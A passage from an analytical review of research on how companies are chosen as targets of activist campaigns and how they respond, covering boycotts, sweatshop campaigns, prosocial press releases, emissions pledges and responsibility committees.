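Social media has clearly made it easier to get a first burst of attention, since a hashtag can replace a press office on the first day of a campaign. In King's data, share prices fell when a boycott was announced and fell further with continued coverage, but most boycotts got little or no continued coverage. Keeping journalists interested for months takes new evidence, further events and people available to answer their calls, which an established organisation is still better placed to provide. King's results on formal organisations may therefore still apply to long campaigns,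 even if a lone user can now start one.

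## Large and well-regarded firms as targets

Activists who need news coverage have good reason to target well-known companies. But the companies that attract the most campaigns don't necessarily lose the most money or concede the most often. The same trait can affect targeting, losses and concessions differently. A large company, for example, makes a better news story than a small one, but it can also afford to sit out a longer boycott.

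### Which clothing companies faced sweatshop campaigns

In the 1990s, US activists campaigned against clothing and footwear companies over conditions in the factories that made their goods. A 2014 study of these campaigns by the sociologists Tim Bartley and Curtis Child follows 151 large US companies from 1993 to 2000, including some that the activists did not target.

Bartley and Child collected 1,467 articles on the industry's labour politics, mainly from two trade journals, *Bobbin* and *Women's Wear Daily*. They found campaigns against 40 of the companies (26.5%), and 60% of those faced campaigns in more than one year. When they checked nine general newspapers, they found only a quarter of the companies targeted in 1994 and half of those targeted in 1996.

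They then estimated how various traits affected the odds that a company would face a campaign in a given year:

| Trait | Measure | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total assets | Higher for larger companies |
| Branded marketer | Sells its own brands but owns no factories | Nearly 20 times those of a general retailer |
| Specialty retailer | Specialises in clothing or footwear | More than 3 times those of a general retailer |
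| Heavy branding | On *Advertising Age*'s lists of leading advertisers or brand successes | More than doubled |
| Good business reputation | Above-average score for its industry in *Fortune*'s list of most admired companies | Nearly 2.5 times |
| Philanthropy | Has a corporate foundation | No clear effect |
| Responsible conduct | In the Domini 400, an index for ethical investors | No clear effect |

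If a company would otherwise have a 10% chance of facing a campaign in a given year, a good business reputation would raise that to about 22%. The multiples come from different models, and the multiple for branded marketers shrinks when branding and reputation are added. The effects of size, branding and reputation persist in the full model.

The case of Tultex, a maker of activewear, suggests that activists don't simply target the companies with the worst practices. A dark, cramped factory in Aguascalientes, Mexico, sewed shirts for Tultex under much the same conditions as a nearby factory that made jeans for Liz Claiborne. Activists scrutinised Liz Claiborne over its Central American suppliers but left Tultex alone. Tultex had invested little in its brands' image, and the business community did not think highly of the company.

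Conduct may still explain part of the pattern. Bartley told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that he and Child suspected branded marketers of squeezing their suppliers harder than other companies did. The study doesn't measure factory conditions at each company, so it can't separate the effect of bad conduct from the effect of a famous name.

Bartley and Child also looked for combinations of traits. In Ohio State University's *Study Finds Why Some Firms are “Named and Shamed” by Activists* (2014), Bartley says that large companies with a prominent brand and a good reputation were "nearly guaranteed to be a target of activism". That claim may rest on only a handful of companies, because the analysis sorted 120 companies into 23 combinations, an average of about five each. The regressions also gave no clear sign that branding or reputation multiplied the odds of being targeted more for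 large companies than for small ones.

*Through the mud or in the boardroom* (Eesley, DeCelles and Lenox, 2016) reports that research on other issues also finds that activists prefer large, visible companies that sell to consumers. It also reports that protests and boycotts attract more media attention, while lawsuits and shareholder votes attract little but are associated with investors seeing more risk. In the clothing industry, size predicted campaigns with lawsuits in much the same way as campaigns without them, although one might expect groups that sue to care less about a company's fame.

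Direct contact with shoppers did not make clothing companies more likely to be targeted, although it had made stores vulnerable to the lunch-counter sit-ins. Bartley and Child suggest, as a hypothesis for future research, that contact with consumers matters most when a campaign concerns consumers' own health, safety or dignity, and that a company's wider image matters more when a campaign asks people to act for others or against distant and indirect risks.

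### Size as exposure and as protection

A large company is easier to recognise, and its decisions affect more people. A big clothing company can dictate terms to its suppliers, so its concessions may change conditions in many more factories than a small rival's would.

Large companies can also afford to defend themselves against campaigns. Amer and Bonardi (2023), in *Firms, activist attacks, and the forward-looking management of reputational risks*, point out that a large company has more resources to improve its practices, fight activists and repair its reputation, which may deter some activists from attacking it. Responding to a campaign also requires legal fees, public relations spending and managers' time, and a large company usually already has staff for this work.

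A large company is more likely to concede than a small one if the cost of refusing grows faster with company size than the cost of conceding. Suppose refusing a demand would cost any company 0.4% of its market value, about the average fall after protests in King and Soule's smaller sample. A company worth $1 billion would lose $4 million, and one worth $100 billion would lose $400 million. If the demand is to withdraw an advertisement, and doing so would cost either company $10 million, only the larger one would lose less by agreeing.

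A demand to inspect every supplier is different, because the cost of complying grows with the company. If the harm activists can do grows at the same rate, size makes no difference to the decision. If that harm is fixed, perhaps because their supporters all live in a few cities, the larger company has more reason to refuse.

*Firm responses to secondary stakeholder action* (Eesley and Lenox, 2006) examined what makes companies respond to activist groups, using more than 600 actions over environmental issues between 1971 and 2003. It started from a theory that managers pay attention to groups according to their power, their legitimacy and the urgency of their claims. Earlier work had relied on managers' perceptions of these groups, whereas this study looked at what companies did.

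Boston College's *What drives firm response to stakeholders*, a brief summary of research on stakeholder requests, reports that companies have responded more to groups with greater financial assets and to requests on issues that the public considers legitimate. A group with little money may struggle to keep up a campaign against a company that can hold out for years.

The same summary reports that companies were more likely to respond positively when a group targeted several of them. King found the opposite for boycotts. Both findings may be right, because they cover different kinds of pressure. A request to several rivals reduces the competitive disadvantage of agreeing, as it did for the Nashville stores that desegregated together. A boycott of several companies may bring too little publicity to each one and leave shoppers with fewer alternatives.

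Comparing how often large and small targets concede can also mislead, because activists don't choose targets at random. If they avoid large companies that are known to fight, the large companies that do face campaigns will be unusually willing to concede, and size will seem to offer less protection than it does. Lenox and Eesley (2009), in *Private Environmental Activism and the Selection and Response of Firm Targets*, addressed this problem by studying the choice of target together with the target's response. They modeled a campaign, derived predictions from observable features of companies, and tested them on U.S. environmental campaigns from 1988 to 2003.

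Visibility seems to help activists win, at least in combination with other factors. *Social Protest and Corporate Change*, the comparative study of campaigns in the 1990s and early 2000s, finds that far-reaching protest helped activists when the target was highly visible, and when it came with supportive government action or heavy media scrutiny. A small protest against a famous company may still fail. The study found several routes to success and several to outcomes that suited the company.

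Visibility also differs from size, because a small clothing label can be better known to consumers than an enormous chemical company.

Resources alone don't decide these disputes. *Reputation, risk, and anti-corporate activism* (King, 2016) describes movements of employees, shareholders and outside protesters that won significant concessions from companies. The movements had no serious advantage in resources, and most company decision-makers probably regarded their aims as radical or marginal.

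There is less evidence on whether large companies suffer more harm. In an earlier study of the sweatshop campaigns (2011), Bartley and Child examined sales, share prices, reputation and specialised ratings. Economic Sociology's *How does “naming and shaming” by Social Movements influence corporations* (2014) reports that the campaigns affected companies' markets and standing "in some circumstances", so they did not reliably harm the companies they targeted.

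In King and Soule's data, share prices fell less after a protest if the company had received heavy media coverage in the previous year. A famous company may therefore attract more campaigns but lose less from each one.

### Insurance or hypocrisy

Researchers disagree about whether a good reputation protects a company from activists. Some argue that a company's good works act as insurance. When something goes wrong, customers and investors are more likely to see it as an accident or an exception, so the company loses less. Activists may also prefer to leave a company alone if it is already improving.

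According to the hypocrisy explanation, a good reputation raises expectations that a company can fail to meet, and the gap between its image and its conduct makes a better story than the conduct alone. One anti-sweatshop activist said "hypocrites are far more interesting than mere wrongdoers".

Both accounts can be right, because a reputation could attract attacks and also reduce the damage they do. Suppose an ordinary company has a 10% chance each year of facing a campaign that would cost it $20 million, while a well-regarded company has a 20% chance of facing one that would cost it $8 million. The well-regarded company faces campaigns twice as often, but its expected loss is $1.6 million a year, compared with $2 million for the ordinary company. A study of which companies get attacked therefore can't show that reputation fails as insurance against harm.

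King and McDonnell (2015), in *Good Firms, Good Targets*, used data on corporate boycotts and found that companies' attempts to build a reputable, socially responsible image made a boycott more likely. They argue that bad behaviour is more noticeable and more damaging in a company that claims to be good, and that activists want the attention that comes with a well-regarded target.

According to Sharon Gilad's review in Jotwell, an online journal that recommends recent scholarship, the study measured this using each company's existing reputation and the number of announcements about social responsibility it had made in the six months before a boycott. Both predicted more boycotts. Gilad finds the reputation result unsurprising, since reputation mostly reflects commercial success and activists already prefer visible companies. The announcement result bothers her more, because it implies that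 activists pressure companies that are trying to behave well and leave worse ones alone.

That result could have other explanations. Gilad mentions that announcements may be a poor guide to conduct and that activists may see through them. A company might also announce more good news because it expects a boycott, since boycott leaders often complain privately before they go public, as those Garrett interviewed did. In that case, the announcements would predict the boycott without having attracted it.

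News coverage could also inflate the apparent effect of reputation. If the boycotts came from newspaper reports, like those in King and McDonnell's other work, the sample would favour highly ranked companies, whose boycotts get more coverage. This is less of a concern in Bartley and Child's study, which used trade journals and also found that a good business reputation attracted campaigns. I therefore trust the finding on reputation more than the one on announcements.

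The online experiment by Baron and colleagues supports the insurance account, because confrontational players treated the company that already had a privacy policy less harshly. But the game left out the publicity that real activists gain by attacking an admired company, which is the main reason to expect them to treat such companies more harshly.

Amer and Bonardi combine the two accounts and argue that companies with middling environmental records have the most to gain from improving. In their view, a company with a very poor record gains little from a first improvement because nobody believes it. A company with an excellent record also gains little, because further improvement makes it a more attractive target and adds hardly any protection. They cite a 2011 study by Minor, who found that spending beyond the level of other responsible companies gave no extra protection.

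To test this, they examined environmental scores from 2001 to 2011 for the 350 largest companies on the London Stock Exchange. As predicted, only companies with middling scores for their industry improved after activists attacked another company in it. But the researchers inferred the two effects from how companies behaved, and did not measure whether a better record reduced the damage from later attacks. The worst performers might also have failed to improve for a simpler reason, such as managers who did not care.

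### Admiration, good conduct and promises

Much of the disagreement comes from using "reputation" to mean different things. *Fortune*'s list measures general admiration among executives, directors and analysts, who rate companies on qualities such as management and use of assets. A company can score well on these qualities while its suppliers mistreat their workers.

A record of responsible conduct is closer to what the insurance account requires. The Domini 400 index included companies that a responsible-investment firm judged to have good social and environmental records. Among clothing companies, neither being in the index nor having a foundation had a clear effect on the odds of a campaign. Bartley and Child also found two rare combinations of traits in which links to philanthropy or social responsibility seemed to offset the risk of being large, but only for companies that were not leading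 advertisers.

The contrast with King and McDonnell may arise because press releases are more visible to the public than investment indexes. A company can appear on an index without most of its customers knowing, while a press release gives activists a claim to quote. If so, a company's public claims about its good conduct attract boycotts more than the conduct itself does. This explanation is only a guess, because the studies also differ in the industries and kinds of campaign they cover. Bartley and Child expected a stronger link between responsibility programmes and sweatshop campaigns after 2000, but mainly because campaigns were pushing companies to adopt the programmes.

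A specific public promise is different because outsiders can compare it with what the company does. The closest thing to a large test is a 2024 study by Brendel and colleagues, which *The Role of NGOs in Corporate Governance* (2025) describes. It covered companies that campaign groups had accused of "washing", or making their environmental or social performance look better than it is. The companies' stock returns fell, and they significantly reduced their carbon emissions.

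This evidence is useful because it covers harm and a change in conduct as well as the attack. It would support the hypocrisy account more strongly if it showed that the accused companies lost more than equally polluting companies that activists criticised only for their pollution. Without that comparison, investors might have been reacting to the pollution or to the prospect of fines. An accusation of washing also doesn't require a definite promise, since a vague advertisement can mislead too.

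Companies with declining reputations may be more likely to concede than the most admired ones. King's 2008 study found that media coverage made more difference when a company's reputation was declining. Boston College's *Failure to maintain reputation increases firms' vulnerability to boycott threats* likewise reports that companies struggling to keep a good reputation may feel more pressure to concede. Targeting an admired company with a secure reputation could therefore attract the most publicity but be a poor way to win a concession.

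### When a company falls short of its own standard

In 1999 the human rights group Global Exchange wanted coffee companies to adopt fair trade practices. It targeted Starbucks, one of its industry's leaders in social responsibility. Deborah James, who ran the group's fair trade work, later said they had picked the company because it had "put themselves in the public eye as a socially responsible company". She added that marketing itself this way left Starbucks open to being exposed when it fell short.

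Starbucks's image helped the activists in two ways. The company had already invited people to judge it by its social responsibility, so activists didn't have to persuade the public that a coffee company should care about farmers. The accusation also threatened an image that Starbucks had paid to build and relied on to sell coffee. A rival that had never mentioned ethics would have had less to lose from the same criticism.

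Starbucks' managers knew that yielding also carried a risk, because it could mark the company as an "easy target" for other groups, according to a study that Amer and Bonardi cite. Baron and Diermeier's model predicts this risk.

Starbucks' claim to social responsibility was broad enough that Global Exchange could say it required fair trade coffee, while Starbucks could point to other good works. Ford faced a narrower standard because its chief executive had promised to make it a more environmentally responsible carmaker. The political scientist David Vogel observed that activists targeted Ford and paid much less attention to competitors that had made no such commitment. A promise with a number and a date would leave even less room for argument, although a company that kept it would also have a better defence.

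The chief executive of the clothing company Phillips-Van Heusen presented himself as a champion of corporate responsibility and sat on the board of Human Rights Watch. US and Guatemalan unions campaigned for workers' right to organise at the company's factory in Guatemala, and protesters also targeted JC Penney, which sold many of Phillips-Van Heusen's clothes. Ralph Armbruster-Sandoval, who studied the campaign, thought the chief executive's image helped make the company a useful target.

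The union succeeded at first, but Phillips-Van Heusen closed the factory in 1999. The workers lost their jobs, and the closure set off new protests.

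## Publicity about good works as a firm's reply

A company can answer a campaign by publicising its charity work, disaster relief or environmental projects, without conceding anything or mentioning the campaign. This common response is a form of impression management, a firm's efforts to shape how its audiences see it.

The company has other options short of conceding. It can stay silent, which is often reasonable. For example, in 1996 the American String Teachers Association called for a boycott of Burger King over a commercial that made cello players look nerdy, a complaint that was unlikely to spread far. The company can also deny the accusation or its responsibility, as Nike did for years over its suppliers' factories. Or it can counterattack, for example by suing its critics or questioning their motives. But denials and counterattacks can keep the accusation in the news, and McDonnell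 and King argue that answering activists directly makes their claims more credible.

Publicity about unrelated good works avoids this problem because it changes the subject. Walmart, for instance, has donated to communities after protests against its new stores. McDonnell and King use the term "prosocial claim" for a public statement that links a firm with a socially valued activity. Their 2013 study tested whether boycotts lead companies to make more of these claims.

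### What boycotted firms announced

McDonnell and King searched the two largest press release services for prosocial claims by 221 boycotted firms in the six months before and after each boycott began. They counted only releases the company sent out itself, and they left out news of awards because a company doesn't control when it receives one. They found 1,283 claims.

Companies in general might have been publicising more good works over these years, so the researchers compared each target with a firm that nobody had boycotted. To choose that firm, they randomly drew three of the 500 largest listed companies that had the same standing as the target in *Fortune*'s list of most admired companies. They kept the one whose earlier number of claims was closest to the target's.

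| Average number of prosocial claims | Six months before | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| 221 boycotted firms | 2.42 | 3.37 |
| 221 matched firms | 2.61 | 2.41 |

(The 2.41 is calculated from the published averages for the boycotted firms and for both groups combined.) The boycotted firms made 39% more claims after the boycott, while the matched firms made slightly fewer. The main regression implies that a boycott raised the rate of claims by about 58% relative to the matched firms. The boycotted firms' other press releases hardly changed, at about 54 in each period, so the increase in claims was not part of a general increase in press releases.

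The increase is only about one extra release per company in six months. Prosocial claims rose from roughly 4% to 6% of the targets' press releases. Companies varied widely, from 12 fewer claims after the boycott to 17 more.

None of the later claims mentioned the boycott, which fits the idea that companies were trying to change the subject. They may still have answered their critics elsewhere, such as in an interview or an ordinary press release.

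The boycott probably caused at least part of the increase. A company that received private warnings might have started its publicity early, which would make the measured increase too small. But whatever provoked the boycott, such as an offensive advertisement, might have led the company to seek good publicity even without a boycott.

### Coverage, rank and earlier claims

Firms made more claims when the boycott got more news coverage. McDonnell and King report that each additional newspaper article raised the rate of claims by about 12%, so five more articles would raise it by about 76%. But they counted both over the same six months, so the figure doesn't show which came first.

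Coverage of a boycott made the most difference to companies that already publicised their good works. Among firms that had made three such claims before the boycott, those facing heavy coverage were more than twice as likely as those facing light coverage to make at least four afterwards. Among firms that had made none, heavy coverage barely changed that likelihood. McDonnell and King attribute this to routine, because a company whose staff know how to write press releases about good works can produce more of them at short notice.

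The effect of a firm's rank depended on how many claims it had made before the boycott. If it had made none, a highly ranked firm had about an 8% chance of making at least four afterwards, compared with less than 1% for an unranked one. At six earlier claims, the chance was about 30% whatever the rank. At ten, it was a little over 50% for highly ranked firms and nearly 70% for unranked ones. McDonnell and King suggest that executives of admired companies feel protected once they have publicised enough good works. But they did not survey executives, and these companies may instead have had fewer good works left to announce.

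These percentages can also give the wrong impression of how firms reacted. A company that regularly makes ten claims in six months will probably make at least four in the next six, with or without a boycott. An earlier draft by McDonnell and King, covering 165 boycotted firms, measured the change in the number of claims instead. In its simplest analysis, neither earlier claims nor rank clearly predicted a larger increase.

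The draft also found that admired firms with many earlier claims increased them the most, whereas the published article found that these firms were the least likely to respond strongly. The two versions used different samples, measures of rank and statistical models. A result that reverses with such choices is weak evidence about how any particular company will react. The link between news coverage and a larger response is more reliable, because it appears in both versions.

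### Whether the releases helped the firm

The study measures what companies announced, which may differ from what they did. Press releases were no more likely to report a donation after the boycotts, and the amounts donated did not change significantly. If those amounts are per release, more releases could still mean more giving in total. The companies may equally have been publicising donations they would have made anyway.

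McDonnell and King examined in the draft whether the claims protected a firm's reputation and whether they took the place of a concession, but the published article tests neither. In the draft, firms that increased their claims more after a boycott were less likely to have their *Fortune* score fall over the next two years. For a firm with a 30% chance of a fall, one more claim would reduce that chance to about 27%.

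That is only weak evidence of protection. Financially healthy companies might find it easier both to pay for good works and to keep a high score. The score also comes largely from business executives and analysts, who may react differently from the shoppers and journalists a boycott is meant to reach. The extra claims also did not make a firm's score more likely to rise.

The draft found almost no relationship between making more claims about good works and conceding, with a correlation below 0.01. In a sample of this size, that is good evidence against a strong tendency for firms to use publicity instead of conceding. The correlation could still be near zero because some firms use publicity to avoid a concession while others use it to repair their image after making one. A burst of good-news releases therefore gives activists little help in predicting whether a company is about to concede.

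### How journalists respond

Publicity about good works can backfire when the company is plainly at fault. Zavyalova, Pfarrer and colleagues (2012), in *Managing the Message*, studied 45 listed US toy companies from 1998 to 2007, 21 of which recalled toys. They used software to classify about 37,500 newspaper articles and blog posts as positive, negative or neutral by their emotional language. They also read more than 5,500 press releases and divided the companies' actions into technical and ceremonial ones. Technical actions dealt with the defect, for example by offering repairs or changing how a factory worked. Ceremonial actions, such as charitable donations and children's contests, drew attention to something else.

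Hasbro put out no press release about a recall of nearly nine million toys in June 2000. Instead, it responded the next day by announcing the winners of an award for courageous teenagers.

Ceremonial actions worsened coverage of a company's own recalls, while technical actions improved it. For a company with recalls one standard deviation above average, the estimates imply that a similar increase in ceremonial actions lowered the balance of positive over negative articles by about six, and that the same increase in technical actions raised it by about three. Ceremonial actions helped only when other toy companies had recalled products.

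Zavyalova and colleagues think journalists see such gestures as superficial or hypocritical when the company itself has done wrong. Alternatively, companies that expect especially bad coverage may put more effort into good publicity. The researchers checked for this but acknowledge they can't be certain about causes. Their ceremonial category is also broad, since it includes celebrity endorsements and company name changes.

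A company that recalls a product has in effect admitted the problem, whereas many boycotts concern disputed accusations or questions that divide the public. In those boycotts, a charitable donation may look less like an evasion. The toy study is therefore most relevant to campaigns with strong evidence of a specific harm, where the technical action that improves coverage will often be close to what the activists are demanding.

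### How activists and shoppers respond

Activists seem to care a lot about how quickly and in what tone a company replies. *Reciprocity in Firm-Stakeholder Dialog* examined how 19 gold-mining companies dealt with 199 governments, businesses, community groups and others between 1993 and 2010. It used news reports to identify 6,068 exchanges in which a group said or did something, the company replied, and the group reacted. The researchers scored each step from −9 (extreme conflict) to +10 (extreme cooperation).

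According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Four Elements of Successful Stakeholder Communication*, groups reacted better overall when the reply was prompt, friendly, substantial and on the subject they had raised. Publicity about unrelated good works does not address that subject. For protesters, communities and campaign groups, however, speed and tone mattered most. These groups reacted worse when a company replied with actions that took time and money instead of words. Perhaps they suspected the company of trying to buy them off, but the scores can't confirm that.

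Some of the apparent benefit of a friendly reply may arise because companies find it easier to be friendly to groups that are already willing to talk, and these groups are also more likely to react well. The mines were all in emerging markets, where a local community can face direct harm and can sometimes block the work. A national campaign group with no stake in a site might be harder to win over with a quick, polite answer.

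A company may not need to reply to consumer protests at all. The University of Iowa's *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave with more social consciousness* quotes the study's researcher as saying that the best response is usually to wait a few months until people return to their normal habits. She gives the US retailer Target as an exception. But Target's sales fell after it scaled back some merchandise under pressure from anti-LGBTQ groups, a decision that drove away shoppers who support LGBTQ rights. Target therefore better illustrates the risk of conceding on a divisive issue than the risk of waiting.

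### When a symbolic reply binds the firm

A company that talks about its virtues may come under pressure to live up to them. McDonnell and King suggest, but did not test, that repeated claims can gradually change a company's character. They name Walmart and Nike as frequent targets that have become practised at making such claims. Claims made in reply to an attack, like those made before one, give activists something to hold the company to, but only if somebody checks them.

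Companies often don't report whether they kept a public promise. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 companies that had set targets for cutting their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. Not all of these targets were replies to campaigns, but they are a useful test because each had a number and a date. By 2021, 633 companies had met their targets and 88 had reported missing them. The other 320 (31%) had stopped mentioning their targets without disclosing the result. Among those that had promised to cut total emissions, rather than emissions per unit of output, the paper calculated that 63% would have missed the target.

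Announcing the targets had improved both media sentiment about the companies and the companies' environmental ratings. Missing the targets had no detectable effect on either, or on share prices. With only 88 failures, the study could have failed to detect a small penalty, but there might have been none, since the media reported only three of the failures.

Those three companies were FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, and all of them had admitted the failure in their reports. In the 12 trading days around the news stories, Kraft Heinz's shares returned 5.8 percentage points less than expected and FedEx's returned 4.2 points less. Gaps of that size are common for a single share, so they may have had nothing to do with the targets. Both companies also faced environmental shareholder proposals the following year. Jiang and colleagues worry that this punishes honest companies more than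 those that quietly drop a target.

Outside scrutiny may make a promise harder to abandon. Companies whose emissions got more media coverage met their targets more often and dropped them less often. But more targets disappeared in countries that required environmental disclosure, perhaps because quietly dropping a target was less embarrassing than officially missing it.

Investors also seem to distinguish between promises that will cost money and those that won't. *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025), a separate study of 2,417 announcements, found that share prices fell on average when companies set emissions targets. They fell further when the company gave more credible details, and the companies with the larger falls later cut their emissions more. Investors probably expected those companies to keep their word and factored the expense into the share price.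 The study found that companies followed through partly because the benefits would come later, once climate regulation took effect. Some also tied executives' pay to environmental goals. Arrangements like these, or a permanent board committee, give managers a reason to keep a promise after press coverage ends.

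## Responsibility committees, reports and openness to activists

Some companies settle with activists almost routinely, while others contest every demand. Sociologists attribute part of the difference to a company's "corporate opportunity structure", meaning the features of its organisation, leaders and staff that affect how easily outsiders can influence it. Baron and Diermeier's bargaining model takes as given the chance that a firm is responsive, but McDonnell and colleagues asked whether activism can raise that chance.

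They expected this to happen in two steps. First, a company under repeated attack adopts something more permanent than the press releases that often follow a boycott, such as a board committee on social responsibility or an annual social responsibility report. Managers may only want to protect the company's image, but the report gives activists information they can use against it, and the committee makes particular directors answerable for the company's conduct. Both make the company easier to influence. Preparing the report can also change who works there. King told Kellogg Insight that these reports often run to 200 or 300 pages, and that companies have to hire experts to produce them, often former activists.

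In 2001 Nike set up a responsibility committee with four independent directors and began publishing a responsibility report. McDonnell and colleagues present Nike as a company that learned to negotiate, and report that it gave in to all but two of the social proposals its shareholders had submitted in the previous 20 years. But that record goes back to the mid-1990s, when Nike was still denying responsibility for its suppliers' factories, so the committee and the report can't explain all of it.

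### How the study scored receptivity

McDonnell and colleagues tested the idea on their sample of 300 large US companies from 1993 to 2009. They measured receptivity, or how readily a firm negotiates with activists, by how the firm responded to shareholder proposals on social issues. They counted settling a proposal as positive, letting shareholders vote on it as neutral, and asking the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for permission to exclude it as negative.

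Suppose a firm receives V proposals in a year, settles P of them and tries to exclude N. Its score is

P(P − N) / V² if P is larger than N

N(P − N) / V² if N is larger than P

and zero if the two are equal. A firm that settles three proposals out of five, allows a vote on one and tries to exclude one scores 3 × 2 / 25 = 0.24. If it settled one and tried to exclude three, it would score −0.24. Settling all five would give it 1, and trying to exclude all five would give it −1.

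Each company received about one proposal every two years on average, so a single decision could determine a firm's score. If a firm received no proposals in a year, the researchers carried its last score forward. About 72% of the yearly scores were zero. Firms with a zero included those that allowed votes, those that settled as many proposals as they fought, and presumably those that had never received one.

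Resistant companies, those with negative scores, received an average of 1.46 proposals and 0.22 boycotts a year, more than twice as many of each as companies with positive scores. This is hard to reconcile with the expectation that activists pick the companies most likely to concede. But the resistant companies were also larger and more often in the news, and both of these attract campaigns.

A company can get a neutral score even if its managers weren't open to hearing the proposal. Skadden's *The 2026 Shareholder Proposal Exclusion Experience and Takeaways for the 2027 Season* (2026), from a law firm that advises companies, explains that many companies allowed votes on proposals they had reasonable grounds to exclude because they expected few shareholders to support them and a dispute wasn't worth the risk.

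The study may soon be impossible to repeat with newer data. In November 2025 the SEC's staff stopped ruling on most company requests to exclude shareholder proposals (Briggs, Ising and colleagues, *Shareholder Proposal Developments During The 2026 Proxy Season*, 2026). In September 2026 the agency proposed abolishing the federal rule on shareholder proposals, which would leave the matter to state law and companies' governing documents (SEC, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)*, 2026).

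### What led firms to adopt committees and reports

Between 1993 and 2009, the share of companies with a responsibility committee rose from about 13% to 28%, and the share publishing a report rose from almost none to about 26%. No company in the sample dropped either one after adopting it.

Companies that faced more campaigns were more likely to adopt responsibility reports and committees. Each additional shareholder proposal in the previous year raised the odds of a first report by about 21%, and each boycott raised the odds of a new committee by about 65%. Adoption was still rare. If a company had a 1% chance of creating a committee in a given year, a boycott would raise it to only about 1.6%.

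McDonnell and colleagues suggest that companies match their response to the threat. A boycott threatens a firm's reputation, so the firm creates a committee that can talk to critics before a grievance becomes public. A shareholder proposal makes investors worry about risk, so the firm publishes information to reassure them.

The evidence for this contrast is weaker than the evidence for the general link between campaigns and adoption. In an analysis of committees and reports together, proposals also predicted new committees, and did so more reliably than boycotts. The sample contained few boycotts, so the study can't show that either tactic is better at producing committees.

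Few of the new reports were direct concessions. Activists submitted 194 proposals asking for a report or for more detail in an existing one, but only three companies published their first report in the year after such a request. No proposal asked for a committee. Companies were probably also following a trend, because the odds of publishing a first report rose by about 27% a year even after adjusting for campaigns and the company's size, performance and media coverage.

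### Whether adopters became more receptive

To test the second step, McDonnell and colleagues paired each adopter with a company that had seemed about equally likely to adopt a committee or report that year but had not done so. They studied 121 adoptions, 77 of reports and 44 of committees, and compared how the two groups' scores changed from the year before adoption:

| Years after adoption | Change among adopters | Change among matched firms | Gap |
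|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.085 | −0.147 | 0.232 |
| 2 | +0.041 | −0.113 | 0.154 |
| 3 | +0.120 | −0.108 | 0.228 |
| 4 | +0.076 | −0.136 | 0.212 |

The adopters' changes are calculated from the other two columns. If every firm received one proposal, a gap of 0.23 could mean that 23 more firms per 100 settled instead of allowing a vote.

Nearly two-thirds of the first-year gap arose because the matched firms became less receptive. The adopters' own scores rose so little that, judging from the published margins of error, the increase could easily be due to chance, though the study still found a difference between the groups. Some evidence cited by McDonnell and colleagues suggests that large companies were generally becoming more hostile to activists. If so, a committee or report may have kept the adopters from following the trend, which would be useful but different from making a resistant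 company receptive.

Across the whole sample, receptivity was almost uncorrelated with having a committee (0.01) or a report (−0.03). These measures could still have had an effect, because the companies under the most pressure adopted them most often and might have been more resistant without them. But with correlations this weak, the finding depends heavily on how well the researchers matched the firms.

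The effect may also be less persistent than it appears, because a company that settled one proposal soon after adopting a committee and then received no more would keep its high score for years. McDonnell and colleagues report that their results held when they scored years without proposals as zero or left them out, which reduces this concern. The later estimates also rest on fewer pairs, with 73 in the fourth year compared with 121 in the first.

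A more serious problem is that some companies may have already decided to change before they created a committee. A new chief executive who wants better relations with activists might create a committee and also settle more proposals. The new attitude would then explain both the committee and the settlements. Matching companies on size, performance and past campaigns can't correct for this, because the matched companies would still differ in attitude.

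The researchers tested a related explanation, that adopters were becoming more responsible in general. They repeated the comparison with social performance ratings from KLD, a research firm, and found no significant difference between the groups. But a chief executive can become more open to negotiation without immediately improving the company's ratings. The ratings were also missing for more than a quarter of the yearly observations, and the researchers filled the gaps with statistical estimates. A law that required some companies to create committees regardless of their managers' attitudes could provide stronger evidence.

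### From agreement to conduct

The KLD result also weakens the case that committees and reports improve companies' conduct. Companies that adopted them became more willing to settle than their matched firms, but their rated conduct did not improve relative to those firms. An improvement may have taken longer to appear or been too small for the ratings to detect.

The score can also miss real changes. In 2011 McDonald's shareholders voted down a proposal to replace its foam cups, but the company switched to paper cups in its US restaurants within two years. The scoring rule treats allowing a vote as neutral, so McDonald's would have scored higher if it had settled the proposal and then done nothing.

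*From Commitment to Implementation* (Berridge and Gerson, 2024) provides the best evidence that settlements lead to action, though Berridge and Gerson both work for Ceres, which supports climate proposals and so has an interest in the result. They examined 66 climate commitments that companies made in 2021 in return for the withdrawal of a proposal. By their count, companies had fully or mostly carried out 73% of the commitments after three years and partly carried out 23%. They judged only two as not met. One was Bank of America's promise to stop financing fossil fuel development in the Arctic, which the bank replaced with "enhanced due diligence".

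This record is better than that of companies with emissions targets for 2020, nearly a third of which quietly dropped them. An investor who has withdrawn a proposal in return for a promise has a reason to check whether the company keeps it, and can file another proposal if it doesn't. The promises may also have been easier to keep, since some companies had promised only to set a target.

David, Bloom and Hillman (2007), in *Investor activism, managerial responsiveness, and corporate social performance*, found that shareholder proposals were followed by worse social performance. They suspect that managers spent resources on resisting activists that could have gone towards improvements. They also found that managers settled more often with shareholders who had power, legitimacy and an urgent claim. A company's receptivity score may therefore depend partly on who submits the proposals. For example,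 a firm could seem to become more open because a large pension fund replaced a small campaign group as its main critic.

Settlements have since become less common. Ballotpedia's *Shareholder proposal withdrawals drop to 10-year low* (2024) reports that fewer activists withdrew proposals before a vote that year than in any other year of the decade. Any lasting effect of committees and reports was too small to prevent the decline.

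### The politics of leaders and staff

A company's openness may also depend on the beliefs of the people who run it and work there. In *CEO ideology as an element of the corporate opportunity structure*, Briscoe, Chin and Hambrick (2014) used chief executives' political donations to measure how liberal or conservative the executives were. They examined where employees formed lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender groups between 1985 and 2004, when joining one could be risky. Employees were more likely to form these groups under liberal chief executives. The link was stronger when the chief executive had more power, when the workplace was more conservative and when the movement was still young.

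The study measured whether employees organised, so it doesn't show that liberal chief executives conceded more. *Effects of Movements and Opportunities* partly connects organising to concessions. It found that having an organised employee group increased the rate at which Fortune 500 companies adopted health benefits for same-sex partners.

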